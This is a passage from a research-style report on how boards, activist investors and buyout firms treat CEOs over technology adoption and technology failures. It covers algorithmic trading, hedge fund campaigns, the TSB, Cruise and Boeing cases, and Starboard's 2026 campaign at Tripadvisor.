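The number of accidents the rule has prevented is hard to measure, because a blocked order leaves no loss to count. Knight's case shows that a broker could misunderstand the rule for a year without anyone correcting it. But every broker must have the same kinds of limits, so a cautious CEO who spends time and money on them should not fall behind competitors who would otherwise skip them. The CEO's signature adds a personal duty, though a light one in this case.

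### Algorithms and dismissals

Computer trading may also have changed how boards judge CEOs in every industry. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Affect Forced CEO Turnover?*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024) studied 1,739 US companies from 2012 to 2019 and asked whether boards pay less attention to a company's share returns when algorithms do more of the trading in its shares. They did not study whether the companies themselves use algorithms.

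Algorithmic trading could make share prices more or less useful to boards judging a CEO. Algorithms quickly build public news into share prices, which should make returns a better guide to the CEO's performance. But they may also discourage investors from looking for new information. Suppose a fund spends months investigating a retailer and concludes that its CEO will handle a new technology badly. When the fund starts to sell, algorithms detect the pattern and lower the prices they offer. The fund earns less from its research, so it may not do similar research again, and the share price then contains less information that the board doesn't already have.

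Kim and colleagues found that the second effect was stronger. They ranked companies from 0 to 1 by their share returns relative to their industry, and again by the amount of algorithmic trading in their shares. The central part of their regression is:

probability of forced departure = a − 0.151 × return rank + 0.085 × return rank × algorithm rank + other terms

The effect of returns on forced departures is −0.151 at companies with the least algorithmic trading and −0.066 (−0.151 + 0.085) at those with the most, which is about 56% weaker. The percentage is less certain than the direction, because the other terms in the model also change the effect of returns. In a simpler version of the model, moving from the worst returns to the best lowered the chance of a forced departure by 5.8 percentage points on average.

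Companies with more algorithmic trading may differ in other ways that affect dismissals. To address this, Kim and colleagues used each company's earlier share price to predict its algorithmic trading, and found the same pattern. They chose share price because US shares generally trade in steps of one cent, which is 0.1% of a $10 share but only 0.01% of a $100 share. Proportionally smaller steps favor algorithms, which can update their prices constantly. This method works only if the earlier price does not affect how boards respond to returns in any other way. It might, since a high share price may reflect past success that makes a board more patient.

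Several other results support their explanation. The effect was stronger at companies in competitive industries and those with more intangible capital, where outside investors are more likely to know something the directors do not. It was also stronger where directors seemed poorly informed. It did not depend on how well shareholders could hold the board to account, which makes it less likely that weak boards were using noisy prices as an excuse to keep their CEOs.

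This can both help and hurt a CEO who adopts a technology slowly. If investors mark down the shares because they dislike the delay, the board is less likely to act on the fall. But Kim and colleagues also found that boards put more weight on accounting profits where algorithmic trading was heavier. Profits reflect the cost of caution at once, while a share price can also include the benefit of avoiding an accident, if investors expect the company to avoid one.

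## Activist hedge funds and private equity buyouts, 1994 to 2019

Since the 1990s, activist hedge funds have used minority stakes to press for changes in how companies are run, while private equity firms have bought most or all of a company and made the changes themselves. Researchers have matched both kinds of investment with data on computer spending or the hiring of IT staff, which studies of 1980s takeovers rarely do.

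### How a campaign runs

An activist fund begins by buying shares quietly. In this period, US law required an investor who passed 5% of a company's shares and wanted to influence it to disclose the stake and its purpose within 10 days, in a filing called Schedule 13D. Brav, Jiang and Kim (2015) used these filings and news reports to count 2,624 campaigns at US companies between 1994 and 2011 in *Recent advances in research on hedge fund activism*.

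The median opening stake was 6.4% of the shares and cost $13.5 million. Only about one fund in 20 held more than 22%. A fund with a stake that small cannot outvote the other shareholders, so it has to persuade them. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning 0.02% of the company, according to Fortune (2025).

Most campaigns start with private talks, and in about 43% of them the fund's only public step was to say it would talk regularly with the board or managers. If talks fail, the fund may publish a letter criticizing the managers, put a proposal to shareholders or threaten to sue. It may also start a proxy contest, in which shareholders choose between the fund's candidates for the board and the company's. Shareholders can split the seats between the two sides, as they did at the oil refiner Phillips 66 in 2025, where the activist fund Elliott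 won two of the four seats at stake (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The Recent Evolution of Shareholder Activism in the United States*). Most proxy contests that year ended in a withdrawal or a settlement before any vote.

In a settlement, the company typically gives the fund some say over who joins the board, and the fund stops its public campaign. *Dancing With Activists* (Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues, 2019) found that settlements seldom specify the changes in leadership or operations that the activist wants. Those changes, including the CEO's departure, tend to come later. INSEAD Knowledge describes the example of the restaurant chain Chipotle, which added four directors in December 2016. Two of them were affiliated with the activist Bill Ackman, who agreed to limit his stake and make no public comments about the company. About a year later the CEO stepped down, and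 Ackman helped recruit the replacement.

CEO turnover roughly doubles after a campaign, according to the 2015 review by Brav and colleagues, in line with Jenter and Lewellen's estimate. Yet activists rarely make the CEO the focus of a campaign. Pressure on the CEO more often comes afterwards, according to the law firm Cooley's *Shareholder Activism*, which reports a record 32 departures under activist pressure in 2025. It also reports that 18% of US campaigns over the past year began after a change of CEO, so a departure close to a campaign is not always the result of it.

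Companies also react to campaigns against other companies. Studies summarized in the 2015 review found that companies at risk of a campaign raised their payouts to shareholders, cut investment and replaced their CEOs more often, before any activist had targeted them. Spending on computers is a form of investment, so the threat of a campaign could slow adoption as easily as speed it up.

### What activists look for

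Brav and colleagues also compared targets with other listed companies. Funds favored companies that were small, cheap relative to their assets, less profitable than their peers and slow to pay dividends, and that had many institutional shareholders, whose support the funds would need. Targets also spent less on R&D, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

According to the review, hedge funds are seldom experts in a target's business, so they look for faults that recur across companies, such as low payouts or a weak board. They can then reuse the same arguments, which other investors will understand. It is harder to argue that a particular factory or bank should have replaced its computers sooner.

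The demands fit this explanation. In nearly 60% of campaigns, the fund made only a general demand for a higher share price. About 18% concerned business strategy, which covers efficiency, restructuring, mergers and growth. The review has no category for technology, so explicit complaints about slow adoption were probably a small part of that 18%.

### Computer spending at target factories

Slow adopters may still have been overrepresented among the targets, even if activists did not complain about slow adoption. *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Brav, Jiang and Kim, 2011) provides the most direct evidence. It matches 368 campaigns from 1994 to 2007 with US census records of individual factories. The records follow a factory even after its owner sells it or leaves the stock market, which matters because about a quarter of targets disappear from the standard database of listed companies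 within two years.

The census data include computer spending only from 2001, so the technology results cover 2001 to 2009. The researchers divided each factory's computer spending by its previous year's capital stock (buildings and equipment). They compared target factories with others in the same industry and year, adjusting for the factory's age and the number of factories its owner had.

| Year | Gap between target factories and their peers, as % of capital |
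|---|---|
| 3 years before the campaign | −5.5 |
| 2 years before | −9.0 |
| 1 year before | −12.4 |
| Year of the campaign | −15.0 |
| 1 year after | −6.3 |
| 2 years after | −5.6 |
| 3 years after | −4.9 |

Target factories were clearly behind when the activist arrived, and the gap then more than halved. The paper estimates that they caught up by 8% to 9% of capital over the first one to two years. This improvement is statistically significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one as large between 5% and 10% of the time. By the third year, the estimate is too imprecise to be significant even at that level.

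The direction of these results is more believable than their size. A second analysis, using the logarithm of computer spending, implies that target factories spent about 25% less than their peers in the year of the campaign. For that shortfall to equal 15% of capital, the peers would have to spend 60% of their capital stock on computers every year, which is implausible for a factory. A few factories with very little recorded capital may be inflating the averages. In the second analysis, the catch-up is too small to distinguish from zero.

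The table also shows that the gap was about the same three years after a campaign as three years before it. Target companies had been doing worse before the campaign, and a struggling company may postpone buying computers and resume when business improves, with or without an activist. The researchers tested this explanation for productivity by following factories whose productivity had fallen just as much but whose owners no activist had targeted, and found no recovery. They did not report the same test for computers.

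### Computers and productivity

The study's main measure is total factor productivity, the output that a factory produces beyond what its inputs predict:

log output = a + b × log capital + c × log labor + d × log materials + productivity

Over the three years after a campaign, productivity at target factories rose 5.2% to 11.8% of a standard deviation, depending on the model. The higher figure corresponds to about 4% more output from the same inputs.

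Brav and colleagues then divided the factories by how much their computer spending had changed. Productivity rose by 0.134 standard deviations where the change was above the median and by 0.045 where it was below. That difference is well within the range of chance, though its direction is consistent with new computers being part of the improvement. Output per hour of work rose by about 14% in industries where computers made up a large share of investment and by about 5% in other industries, a difference just short of statistical significance at the 10% level.

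Even a reliable difference would not prove that the computers raised productivity. An activist who gets a company to buy computers may also get it to close a wasteful production line. And a factory that is already recovering has more money to spend on equipment.

### When a passive investor turns activist

Funds choose their targets, so a company may improve after a campaign simply because the fund was good at spotting companies about to recover. Brav and colleagues used a feature of the disclosure rules to separate the effect of choosing a company from that of pressing it to change.

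An investor who passes 5% but does not want to influence the company can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G. If the investor later decides to press for changes, it must switch to Schedule 13D. The size of the stake usually stays about the same at that point, and the main thing that changes is what the fund intends to do with it. The researchers compared companies whose investor switched with companies whose investor stayed passive:

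change in performance over three years = g × switch + controls + fund effect + year effect + error

The fund effect accounts for some funds picking companies better than others, so *g* should measure the effect of the switch itself. The sample included 199 switches. Companies whose investor switched improved their return on assets by 3.3 percentage points more than the others, and their productivity by an extra 12.6% of a standard deviation. When the researchers also controlled for industry, the estimates fell to 2.5 points and 8.5%, and neither was statistically significant.

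This is better evidence than a comparison before and after a campaign, but the fund still decides when to switch. It may switch when it learns that the managers are ready to give way or that a problem is easy to fix. Brav and colleagues accept that making a randomly chosen passive investor switch might not have the same effect. They argue only that the companies the funds chose to press would have improved less if the funds had stayed passive.

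More importantly for the question of slow adoption, the switching test covers productivity and profits but not computer spending. The evidence that activists improved performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they caused companies to buy computers. The factory results also leave out the roughly 70% of targets outside manufacturing, including banks and retailers.

### Less research, more patents

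Activism had a different effect on research. *Shareholder Power and Corporate Innovation* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) studied the targets that had filed at least one patent, about 30% of the total. Their R&D spending fell significantly in the five years after a campaign, but the number of patents and the citations per patent, a common measure of a patent's importance, held steady or rose.

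The improvement came mainly from companies that had held patents in many fields and then concentrated on their main ones. Targets sold unusually many patents, mostly outside their specialty, and those patents received more citations after the sale. Inventors who stayed became more productive than inventors at similar companies, while those who left did better at their new employers. Activists seldom made demands about research, and the paper presents these changes as a by-product of their more usual demand that a company sell the parts of its business that do not fit.

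The patent results may be too favorable, because research takes years to produce a patent. Some patents filed after a campaign must have come from work the company paid for earlier, and the effect of lower R&D spending may appear only after the study ends. Patents also measure invention rather than adoption, so a company can patent a great deal while its factories use outdated machines.

If both the factory and patent results are right, activists favor computers that make existing factories more efficient over research into possible replacements for a company's main product. The computers can pay for themselves within a few years, whereas the research often fails. Mary Benner found a similar preference among securities analysts.

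### Buyouts and IT staff

A private equity firm has more power than an activist because it controls the company. If slow managers are the obstacle to adoption, a buyout should remove that obstacle. A supermarket chain that a private equity firm bought in 2007 fits this idea. The new owners spent months installing a data system to manage stock and set prices, and profits rose significantly.

The example comes from Agrawal and Tambe (2016), in *Private equity and workers' career paths*, who looked for the same pattern across 4,193 US buyouts. They used résumés from a large job-search website to count how many IT workers joined each company every year. Their regression was:

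log of IT workers hired = b × after buyout + company effect + year effect + error

The company effect accounts for some companies always hiring more IT workers than others, and the year effect accounts for increases in hiring across all companies. IT hiring rose by about 3% to 7% after a buyout. The increase was small and statistically insignificant for buyouts between 1995 and 2000, but about 10% for those from 2003. Private equity firms therefore seem to have pushed IT when internet-based systems were spreading quickly, rather than at all times.

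Employees' later careers provide some support for this. People who worked at a company during its buyout went on to spend 6 to 9 percentage points more of their time employed than similar people elsewhere. The benefit was largest in jobs that involved analyzing data, solving problems or using computers, and appeared only for people who stayed at least 1.3 years after the deal. Agrawal and Tambe conclude that, by working with the new systems, these employees learned skills that other employers wanted.

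A German study at first reached the opposite conclusion. Antoni, Maug and Obernberger (2017), in *Private Equity and Human Capital Risk*, followed 147,116 employees through buyouts between 2002 and 2008 and found no evidence of technological modernization. They tested for it indirectly, by checking whether employees with low or medium skills had lost out to others, as they should have if the new owners had introduced technology that replaces routine work. The study found that they had not.

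In the published version, Antoni, Maug and Obernberger (2019) added data on the tools that each job requires and softened the conclusion. In the first two years after a buyout, the number of jobs that use advanced tools, such as mobile robots, 3D printers or machine learning software, grew by 5.4 percentage points more than the number of other jobs, relative to comparable workplaces. This result is significant only at the 10% level, and the study made nine such two-year comparisons of job growth, so one could easily have passed that test by chance. After five years the difference was no longer significant. For a broader group of jobs that use computers heavily, the two-year estimate was slightly negative.

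The two studies partly measure different things. Agrawal and Tambe count IT workers who join a company but do not subtract those who leave. In Germany, buyouts raised both departures and hiring for most kinds of employee, while total employment fell by about 9% over five years relative to comparable workplaces. If American buyouts had a similar effect, some of the extra IT hires may have replaced people who left. However, staff turnover alone does not easily explain why the American effect appeared only after 2000, or why employees in computer-based jobs gained the most. On balance, US buyouts in the 2000s probably brought some IT upgrading, but German buyouts brought little detectable upgrading.

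Neither study shows that private equity firms chose companies because they were behind in adopting technology. Agrawal and Tambe acknowledge that the buyers may have picked companies with good investment opportunities that outsiders cannot observe. Some of those companies might have upgraded without a buyout.

### Do activists shorten horizons?

Critics of activism, including judges, corporate lawyers and some business school professors, argue that it raises share prices now but reduces later profits. Two CEO coaches agreed in Fortune, writing that activists usually sell soon after they get involved. Among completed campaigns, the median time from the first filing to the fund's exit was 348 days, according to the review by Brav and colleagues. But that figure leaves out investments still under way, and it counts a fund as having exited once its stake falls below 5%. The funds' overall trading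 suggests that they hold investments for nearly two years on average.

A short holding period rewards short-sighted decisions only if investors undervalue long-term projects. Suppose canceling a technology project would save a company costs with a present value of $150 million but give up profits with a present value of $200 million. If investors understand the project, canceling it immediately lowers the company's market value by $50 million, and even a fund that plans to sell the next day loses money. If they see the costs but overlook the future profits, the market value rises by $150 million and the fund can sell at a gain. The critics get some support from research, cited in the patent study by Brav and colleagues, showing that the stock market ignores information about companies' past success with R&D.

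Defenders reply that the damage should eventually lower the share price, and on average it does not. Shares in target companies rose by about 5% more than the market in the weeks around the announcement, and the gain did not reverse over the following five years. The productivity gains are also hard to explain as financial engineering, since borrowing more or paying a larger dividend does not make a factory produce more.

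Some of the shareholders' gain may have come from workers and bondholders. Pay per hour barely rose at target factories while output per hour rose by 8.4%. The review also cites a study in which bondholders lost 3.9% around the first filing and another 4.5% over the next year. However, other studies found that creditors gained when activists focused on monitoring managers.

A more serious challenge is that the average gain may not extend to larger companies. In *Long-term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions* (2019), Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure found that the positive long-term returns came from the smallest fifth of targets, which had an average market value of only $22 million. When they weighted companies by size, long-term returns were indistinguishable from zero. They found no improvement in operating performance when they compared targets with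 companies that had performed similarly beforehand, and no evidence that activism harmed shareholders.

This conflicts with the factory study, which found gains relative to factories with a similar earlier decline. The two studies used different samples, and the factory study could follow businesses after a sale. But many of the favorable results come from overlapping research teams using the same list of campaigns, so they are not fully independent.

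The evidence does not support the claim that activists generally ruin the companies they target within a few years, which is the strongest version of the short-termism complaint. It is much less informative about decisions whose benefits come later, such as delaying a technology to avoid a rare accident.

### Targeting and successors

The factory data partly support the claim that activists target companies that lag in adopting technology. Activists' targets were behind on computers and fell further behind as the campaign approached. But they also had lower valuations and profits than their peers, and none of these studies tested whether low computer spending attracted activists when valuation and profits were equal. A company that had held back on purpose would also have looked the same in the census data as one that had neglected its equipment.

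The successors test is closer to settled than it was for the 1980s, but it remains open. After an activist campaign, CEO turnover doubles and computer spending appears to recover, but no study shows that spending recovered at the companies that changed their CEO. A CEO who fears dismissal may buy computers to keep the job. The buyout studies have the same gap because they measure what happens after a change of owner, not a change of CEO.

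Researchers could now run this test by matching the census records of computer spending, which begin in 2001, with the database of CEO departures that Gentry, Harrison and colleagues compiled.

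## Executives removed after technology failures, 2005 to 2024

Executives can also lose their jobs when a technology they adopted too quickly or carelessly fails. If boards punish failure more reliably than delay, executives have a reason to be careful, which could offset the pressure to hurry. Failures are easier to study than delays because they usually have a date and newspapers often report them.

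### Share prices after IT failures

*Effects of information technology failures on the market value of firms* (Bharadwaj, Keil and Mähring, 2009) examined 213 newspaper reports of IT failures at listed companies over ten years. The companies' shares had an average abnormal return of −2% over two days. The fall was larger after severe failures and at companies with earlier IT failures. Investors also reacted more negatively when a new system failed during its introduction than when an existing one broke down.

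That last result suggests that investors penalize botched adoption in particular, though part of the fall may be a penalty for delay, since a company that fails to install a new system waits longer for its benefits. The average also covers only failures serious enough for newspapers to report.

Even so, the fall was less than half the 5.25% that followed announcements of late product launches. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different companies and events, but it does not support the idea that investors punish failure more than lateness.

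### Cyberattacks and CEO pay

*What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) covers 307 attacks on 224 listed companies between 2005 and 2017. All the attacks exposed personal information, and US state laws require companies to disclose such breaches, so they could not easily be hidden. Shares fell by an average of 0.84% over three days, or about $495 million per attack, because the targets were mostly large.

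An attack can succeed because a company adopted a new system hastily or because it neglected to update old software. The study is therefore better evidence about careless management of technology than about the speed of adoption.

Investors reacted to more than the immediate costs of cyberattacks. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared the fall in market value with known costs at 21 companies. The companies lost $24.2 billion of market value, while investigations, repairs and penalties cost about $1.2 billion. The comparison includes only attacks after which shares fell, which exaggerates the gap. Competitors' shares also fell by an average of 0.37%, so a careful company can lose value because of a competitor's weak security.

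Boards responded to cyberattacks by changing how they paid their CEOs. Kamiya and colleagues compared attacked companies with similar companies that had not been attacked. Over the three years after an attack, bonuses fell by 5 percentage points as a share of the CEO's total pay, stock options fell by 6.6 points, and restricted stock, which a CEO cannot sell immediately, rose by 10.4 points.

Switching from options to stock makes risky projects less attractive. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a risky project is equally likely to raise the price to $150 or lower it to $50. An option to buy a share at $100 is worth $50 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, for an average of $25. Without the project, the option is worth nothing. A restricted share is worth $100 on average with or without the project, so its owner gains nothing on average by taking the risk.

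Boards reduced the CEO's incentive to take risks, but total pay did not change significantly. They also did not replace significantly more CEOs, though the study could have missed a moderate increase. Its pay data cover only 88 attacks, and its test of CEO departures uses the same database. If about 12% of CEOs normally leave each year, then in a simple one-year comparison of 88 attacked companies with 88 others, the departure rate would have to roughly double before chance became an unlikely explanation.

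### Which executives take the blame

Other research did find more departures. In *The impact of information security breach incidents on CIO turnover*, Banker and Feng (2019) studied chief information officers (CIOs), the executives in charge of IT. They sorted data breaches by cause: system deficiencies, such as badly designed software or hacks of poorly maintained systems; fraud by people such as employees or contractors; and human error, such as losing a laptop.

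A breach caused by a system deficiency made a chief information officer (CIO) 72% more likely to leave. If 10% of CIOs would normally leave in a year, about 17% would leave after such a breach. Breaches caused by fraud or human error had no such effect on CIOs. CEOs were more likely to leave after breaches caused by either system deficiencies or human error, while no kind of breach significantly affected departures of chief financial officers. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Banker and Feng conclude that boards blame executives for problems within their direct control. They also warn that a dismissal may be a symbolic gesture to investors.

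The disagreement over CEOs may come from how the studies counted breaches and departures. Kamiya and colleagues left out breaches caused by employees' mistakes and counted every change of CEO. Banker and Feng excluded retirements, promotions, deaths and departures caused by mergers, which makes an increase in dismissals easier to detect. However, Daniele Bianchi, a finance researcher at Warwick Business School, also found that companies do not typically fire their managers after a breach, according to COVER's *Firms pay bosses more and shareholders less after a cybersecurity breach*. The evidence that CIOs lose their jobs because of breaches is therefore stronger than the evidence that CEOs do.

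Boards may react more strongly when poor IT threatens the company's accounts. US companies must disclose a "material weakness", a flaw in their controls that could let a major accounting error go unnoticed. *Repairing organizational legitimacy* found that CEOs, CFOs and directors left more often at companies that disclosed an IT-related weakness than at similar companies that did not. *Senior Executives' IT Management Responsibilities* (Masli, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) also found that companies held CEOs accountable for serious IT deficiencies.

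After disclosing a weakness, the companies in the first of these studies hired CEOs, CFOs and directors with more IT expertise and made significant upgrades to their systems. This is some of the closest evidence so far to the successors test, and it suggests that boards wanted better technology, not less. Some of the departing CEOs may have lost their jobs for keeping old systems too long. But a company that cannot vouch for its accounts has other reasons to change its leaders, and the weakness may have had nothing to do with the speed of adoption.

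### Digital transformation in China

In *Turnover at the Top*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2022) attempted something close to the departures test for chairmen and CEOs of non-financial Chinese companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They used 4,895 observations from 2013 to 2020 and measured digital transformation by counting related keywords in annual reports. They concluded that digital transformation makes executives less likely to leave, which would mean that slow adopters lose their leaders more often.

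The study's design does not support this conclusion. The outcome equals 1 for an "active" departure and 0 otherwise, and its average is 0.802. Four-fifths of all chairmen and CEOs cannot have left every year, so the sample evidently consists of executives who left. The study therefore compares active departures with other departures, rather than executives who left with those who stayed.

The categories are also too broad to isolate dismissals. Active departures include dismissals, resignations, departures for personal reasons and departures at the end of a fixed term. The other category includes retirement, illness and legal disputes.

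Even on its own terms, the effect is small. A one-unit increase in the digital score multiplies the odds of an active departure by 0.955. Starting from the average, the calculation is:

original odds: 0.802 ÷ 0.198 = 4.05

new odds: 4.05 × 0.955 = 3.87

new share of active departures: 3.87 ÷ (1 + 3.87) = 79.5%

The share falls from 80.2% to 79.5%. A one-unit increase is also large, given an average score of 0.541. Like the study of CEOs' shareholder letters, this study measures what companies wrote about technology rather than what they installed. It does not change the conclusion of the departures test.

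### Owners who tolerate setbacks

A CEO who expects to be fired if a project fails may avoid risky projects, including good ones. Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013) argue in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* that a company's owners can influence that fear. They studied 803 US companies from 1991 to 1999. Institutions, such as pension and mutual funds, owned 45.5% of the average company. An extra 10 percentage points of institutional ownership was associated with about 7% more patents, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it.

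One possible explanation is that managers are lazy and institutional investors force them to innovate. Another is that these investors follow the company closely enough to distinguish bad luck from bad management, which makes innovation safer for the CEO. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of failing through bad luck. If the board fires the CEO after half of such failures, the project carries a 20% risk of dismissal. If informed owners reduce the chance of dismissal after a failure to 10%, the risk falls to 4%.

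Aghion and colleagues used competition to test whether laziness or fear keeps managers from innovating. If the problem is laziness, institutional investors should matter less in competitive industries, where managers already have to work hard to survive. If it is fear, they should matter more there, because competitors may copy an innovation and leave the CEO with poor results. The link between institutional ownership and patents was strong in the more competitive industries and indistinguishable from zero in the others, which supports fear as the explanation.

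They also examined firings at about 250 large companies between 1988 and 1995. The estimates imply the following increases in the chance that a company fires its CEO after profits fall by 5% of assets:

institutions own up to 25%: 0.05 × 1.274 = 6.4 percentage points

institutions own more than 25%: 0.05 × (1.274 − 1.057) = 1.1 percentage points

Institutional ownership had no similar effect on voluntary departures. The difference in firings is large, but the sample is small and few CEOs in it were fired. The researchers also had to apply each company's 1991 ownership to every year. They had a better test for patents, because joining the S&P 500 index raises institutional ownership for reasons that have little to do with innovation. Patents also rose when companies joined the index, but the researchers did not report the same test for firings.

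By contrast, Guay and colleagues found that large pension funds made CEOs' jobs more exposed to several kinds of industry change. The type of owner may explain some of the conflict between these findings. In the patent study, ownership by institutions that held a wide range of shares and rarely traded was not linked to innovation. Index funds invest in much the same way and have grown greatly since the 1990s, so institutional ownership may protect CEOs less today.

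Informed owners could protect a cautious CEO by the same mechanism if they recognized that the CEO's deliberate restraint had lowered profits. But this extends the theory, since the study measured new inventions and did not examine CEOs who held a technology back.

### TSB, Cruise and Boeing

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system on the weekend of April 20–22, 2018. It could have kept using the systems of its former parent, Lloyds, until 2024, but its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, had aimed to finish the move by the end of 2017. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the UK's bank regulators, describes the delays in its *Final Notice* (2023). In September 2017 TSB postponed the move to early 2018, announcing the change almost a month before its board approved a new plan. The work soon fell behind that plan too, and TSB departed from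 important testing plans to stay on schedule.

TSB's online, telephone and branch banking failed almost immediately after its 2018 IT migration. Up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for weeks, and the failure cost TSB £330 million, as Lunn (2019) reported in *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown*. The law firm Slaughter and May later found that the system had been "neither stable nor complete", according to Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds*.

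TSB's CEO, Paul Pester, agreed to leave in September 2018. The bank gave as its reason that its systems had improved enough to make it the right time to appoint someone new (TSB, 2018). But it had apologized for further disruption only the day before and was still struggling to make its systems work properly, according to the BBC's *TSB boss Paul Pester to step down after IT fiasco*.

Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022, according to Scottish Financial News' *Former TSB CIO fined £81,620 for mismanagement of IT migration*. The fine on the former CIO, Carlos Abarca, followed in April 2023, five years after the migration failed. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that he had relied on a supplier's assurances without properly checking that the supplier was ready. Abarca had played a key part in postponing the migration in 2017, but he was still liable when it later went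 ahead too soon.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its CEO more quickly. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld information about the dragging.

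Kyle Vogt, the CEO of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, resigned on November 19, 2023, after an accident involving one of its cars. In his public statement, he did not blame the accident and said he planned to spend time with his family, though he had told staff that he took responsibility for the company's situation. Cruise dismissed nine other executives in December. A law firm that reviewed Cruise's response blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, so Vogt might have kept his job if the company had handled the aftermath better. Cruise later resumed testing with human safety drivers, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

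Boeing's failure was the deadliest. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model, and a US House committee concluded in 2020 that this competition had put the program under great financial pressure. The pressure to keep up with Airbus may have contributed to the failure that later led to the CEO's removal.

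Boeing's board removed Dennis Muilenburg as CEO on December 23, 2019, nine months after the second crash of a 737 MAX. It said a change was necessary to restore confidence in the company and repair its relationships with regulators and customers. By then regulators worldwide had kept the aircraft grounded for months, and Boeing was about to halt its production. Muilenburg received no severance pay but kept about $60 million in shares and pension benefits. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety, without admitting or denying the charges.

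These cases show that boards do remove CEOs after technology failures, but not how often. They are well known partly because the CEOs left, but Knight Capital's CEO stayed on after the company's trading error. TSB and Cruise were subsidiaries, so their CEOs would be missing from most databases of CEO departures at listed companies.

### Visible failures and gradual losses

TSB's systems failed on a known weekend, and a regulator could name the executive responsible for checking the supplier. LIFFE's slowness to adopt electronic trading can't be traced to a single day, because the harm from delay builds up over years, alongside changes in prices, customers and competitors. A board can therefore easily attribute that harm to something else.

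CEOs' risk of losing their jobs over a technology failure is easier to see than their risk from adopting technology slowly, but it is not necessarily larger. In an invented example, 100 CEOs rush to adopt a technology. Three have a serious failure in a given year, and two of them lose their jobs over it. Another 100 CEOs adopt it slowly, and their weaker results raise the number who leave that year from 10 to 12. Each policy causes two CEOs to lose their jobs. Journalists can name the two who left after a failure, but nobody can tell which two of the 12 slow adopters would otherwise have stayed.

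Executives may therefore fear a failed project more than delay, even when both are equally dangerous to their careers. That could make them more careful, especially with systems whose failure would stop the business. But the studies of failures do not show that going slowly is safer for a CEO, because they leave out companies that adopted quickly without trouble. To compare the two risks, researchers would have to follow fast and slow adopters from the start and count departures in both groups.

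A CEO who prevents a failure may also benefit little from the fear of failure, since the board sees the cost of prevention but not the accident that was avoided. Theories of herding suggest that this fear may weaken further when every competitor takes the same risk, because a board is less likely to blame one CEO for a mistake they all made.

Investors and boards respond mainly to harm that reaches the company. Kamiya and colleagues found in 2020 that when attackers stole personal information that was not financial, such as medical records or emails, share prices fell by an average of only 0.23%, too little to distinguish from zero. The sample included only 47 such attacks, and there is only weak evidence that share prices react differently to attacks on financial data. But people can suffer from the exposure of their medical records even if the company loses no customers. Boeing's share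 price likewise gave its board little reason to act after the first MAX crash, which killed 189 people. The shares reached a record high on March 1, 2019, nine days before the second crash.

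## Activist campaigns and CEO departures over AI, 2023 to 2026

In early 2026 activist investors began to criticize companies openly for adopting AI slowly. In February the hedge fund Starboard Value wrote to the travel website Tripadvisor that the company had been "massively late and incredibly slow" to launch a good AI version of its service (PhocusWire, 2026). Earlier activists seldom made such complaints, so researchers had to look for signs of slow adoption in census records and résumés. Investors in the new campaigns objected to the slowness itself, as the direct channel requires, but they also made other complaints, usually about the share price.

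### Starboard and Tripadvisor

Starboard publicly called for a sale at Tripadvisor before it raised AI. The fund bought more than 9% of the company in July 2025. In October, Starboard's chief executive, Jeff Smith, urged Tripadvisor to sell its restaurant-booking business, TheFork, or put the whole company up for sale, according to Bloomberg's *Starboard Urges TripAdvisor to Weigh Sale, Divest TheFork* (2025). Tripadvisor had recently lost its controlling shareholder, which made it easier for activists to challenge. Its chairman, Greg Maffei, had already faced 70% opposition at the 2025 annual meeting, according to Roughneen (2026), in *AI lights up new avenues for activists while reviving classic themes*.

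In its February letter, Starboard argued that Tripadvisor should act quickly because established companies risked losing their place between customers and suppliers, now that travelers can ask a chatbot to plan a trip. But Smith also complained that the shares had fallen by almost 50% since Matt Goldberg became CEO in July 2022. Tripadvisor had received an offer of $18 to $19 a share in January 2025, and by the time of the letter its shares were worth about half that. Starboard again asked the company to consider a sale and said it would nominate candidates for a majority of the board.

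Tripadvisor (2026) replied that it had already announced large cost cuts and begun looking for ways to sell TheFork. In March it settled with Starboard, agreeing to add four directors, and the fund dropped its own candidates. The first two appointments do not suggest that AI expertise was the priority. Dhiren Fonseca helped create the travel website Expedia and advises an AI company, but Andrew Cates develops property and outdoor resorts. In June Tripadvisor agreed to sell TheFork to American Express for $700 million (Schulz, 2026, *Tripadvisor To Sell TheFork for $700 Million*).

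On November 5, Tripadvisor announced that Goldberg and the board "have agreed" that he will leave. He will go in February 2027 with up to $1.35 million in severance and some of his unvested shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tripadvisor Sets February CEO Exit as Continuing-Operations Revenue Falls 11%* (2026). The chief financial officer is also leaving, for another job. The company said in a filing that neither departure followed a dispute.

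Such denials are weak evidence. When Starbucks replaced its CEO in 2024, it also told regulators there had been no disagreement, but exechange points out that it classified the departure as a termination without cause. Goldberg's severance and the timing, less than eight months after the settlement, suggest that the board wanted a change. They also fit Bebchuk and colleagues' finding that CEOs tend to leave after settlements that do not mention their departure.

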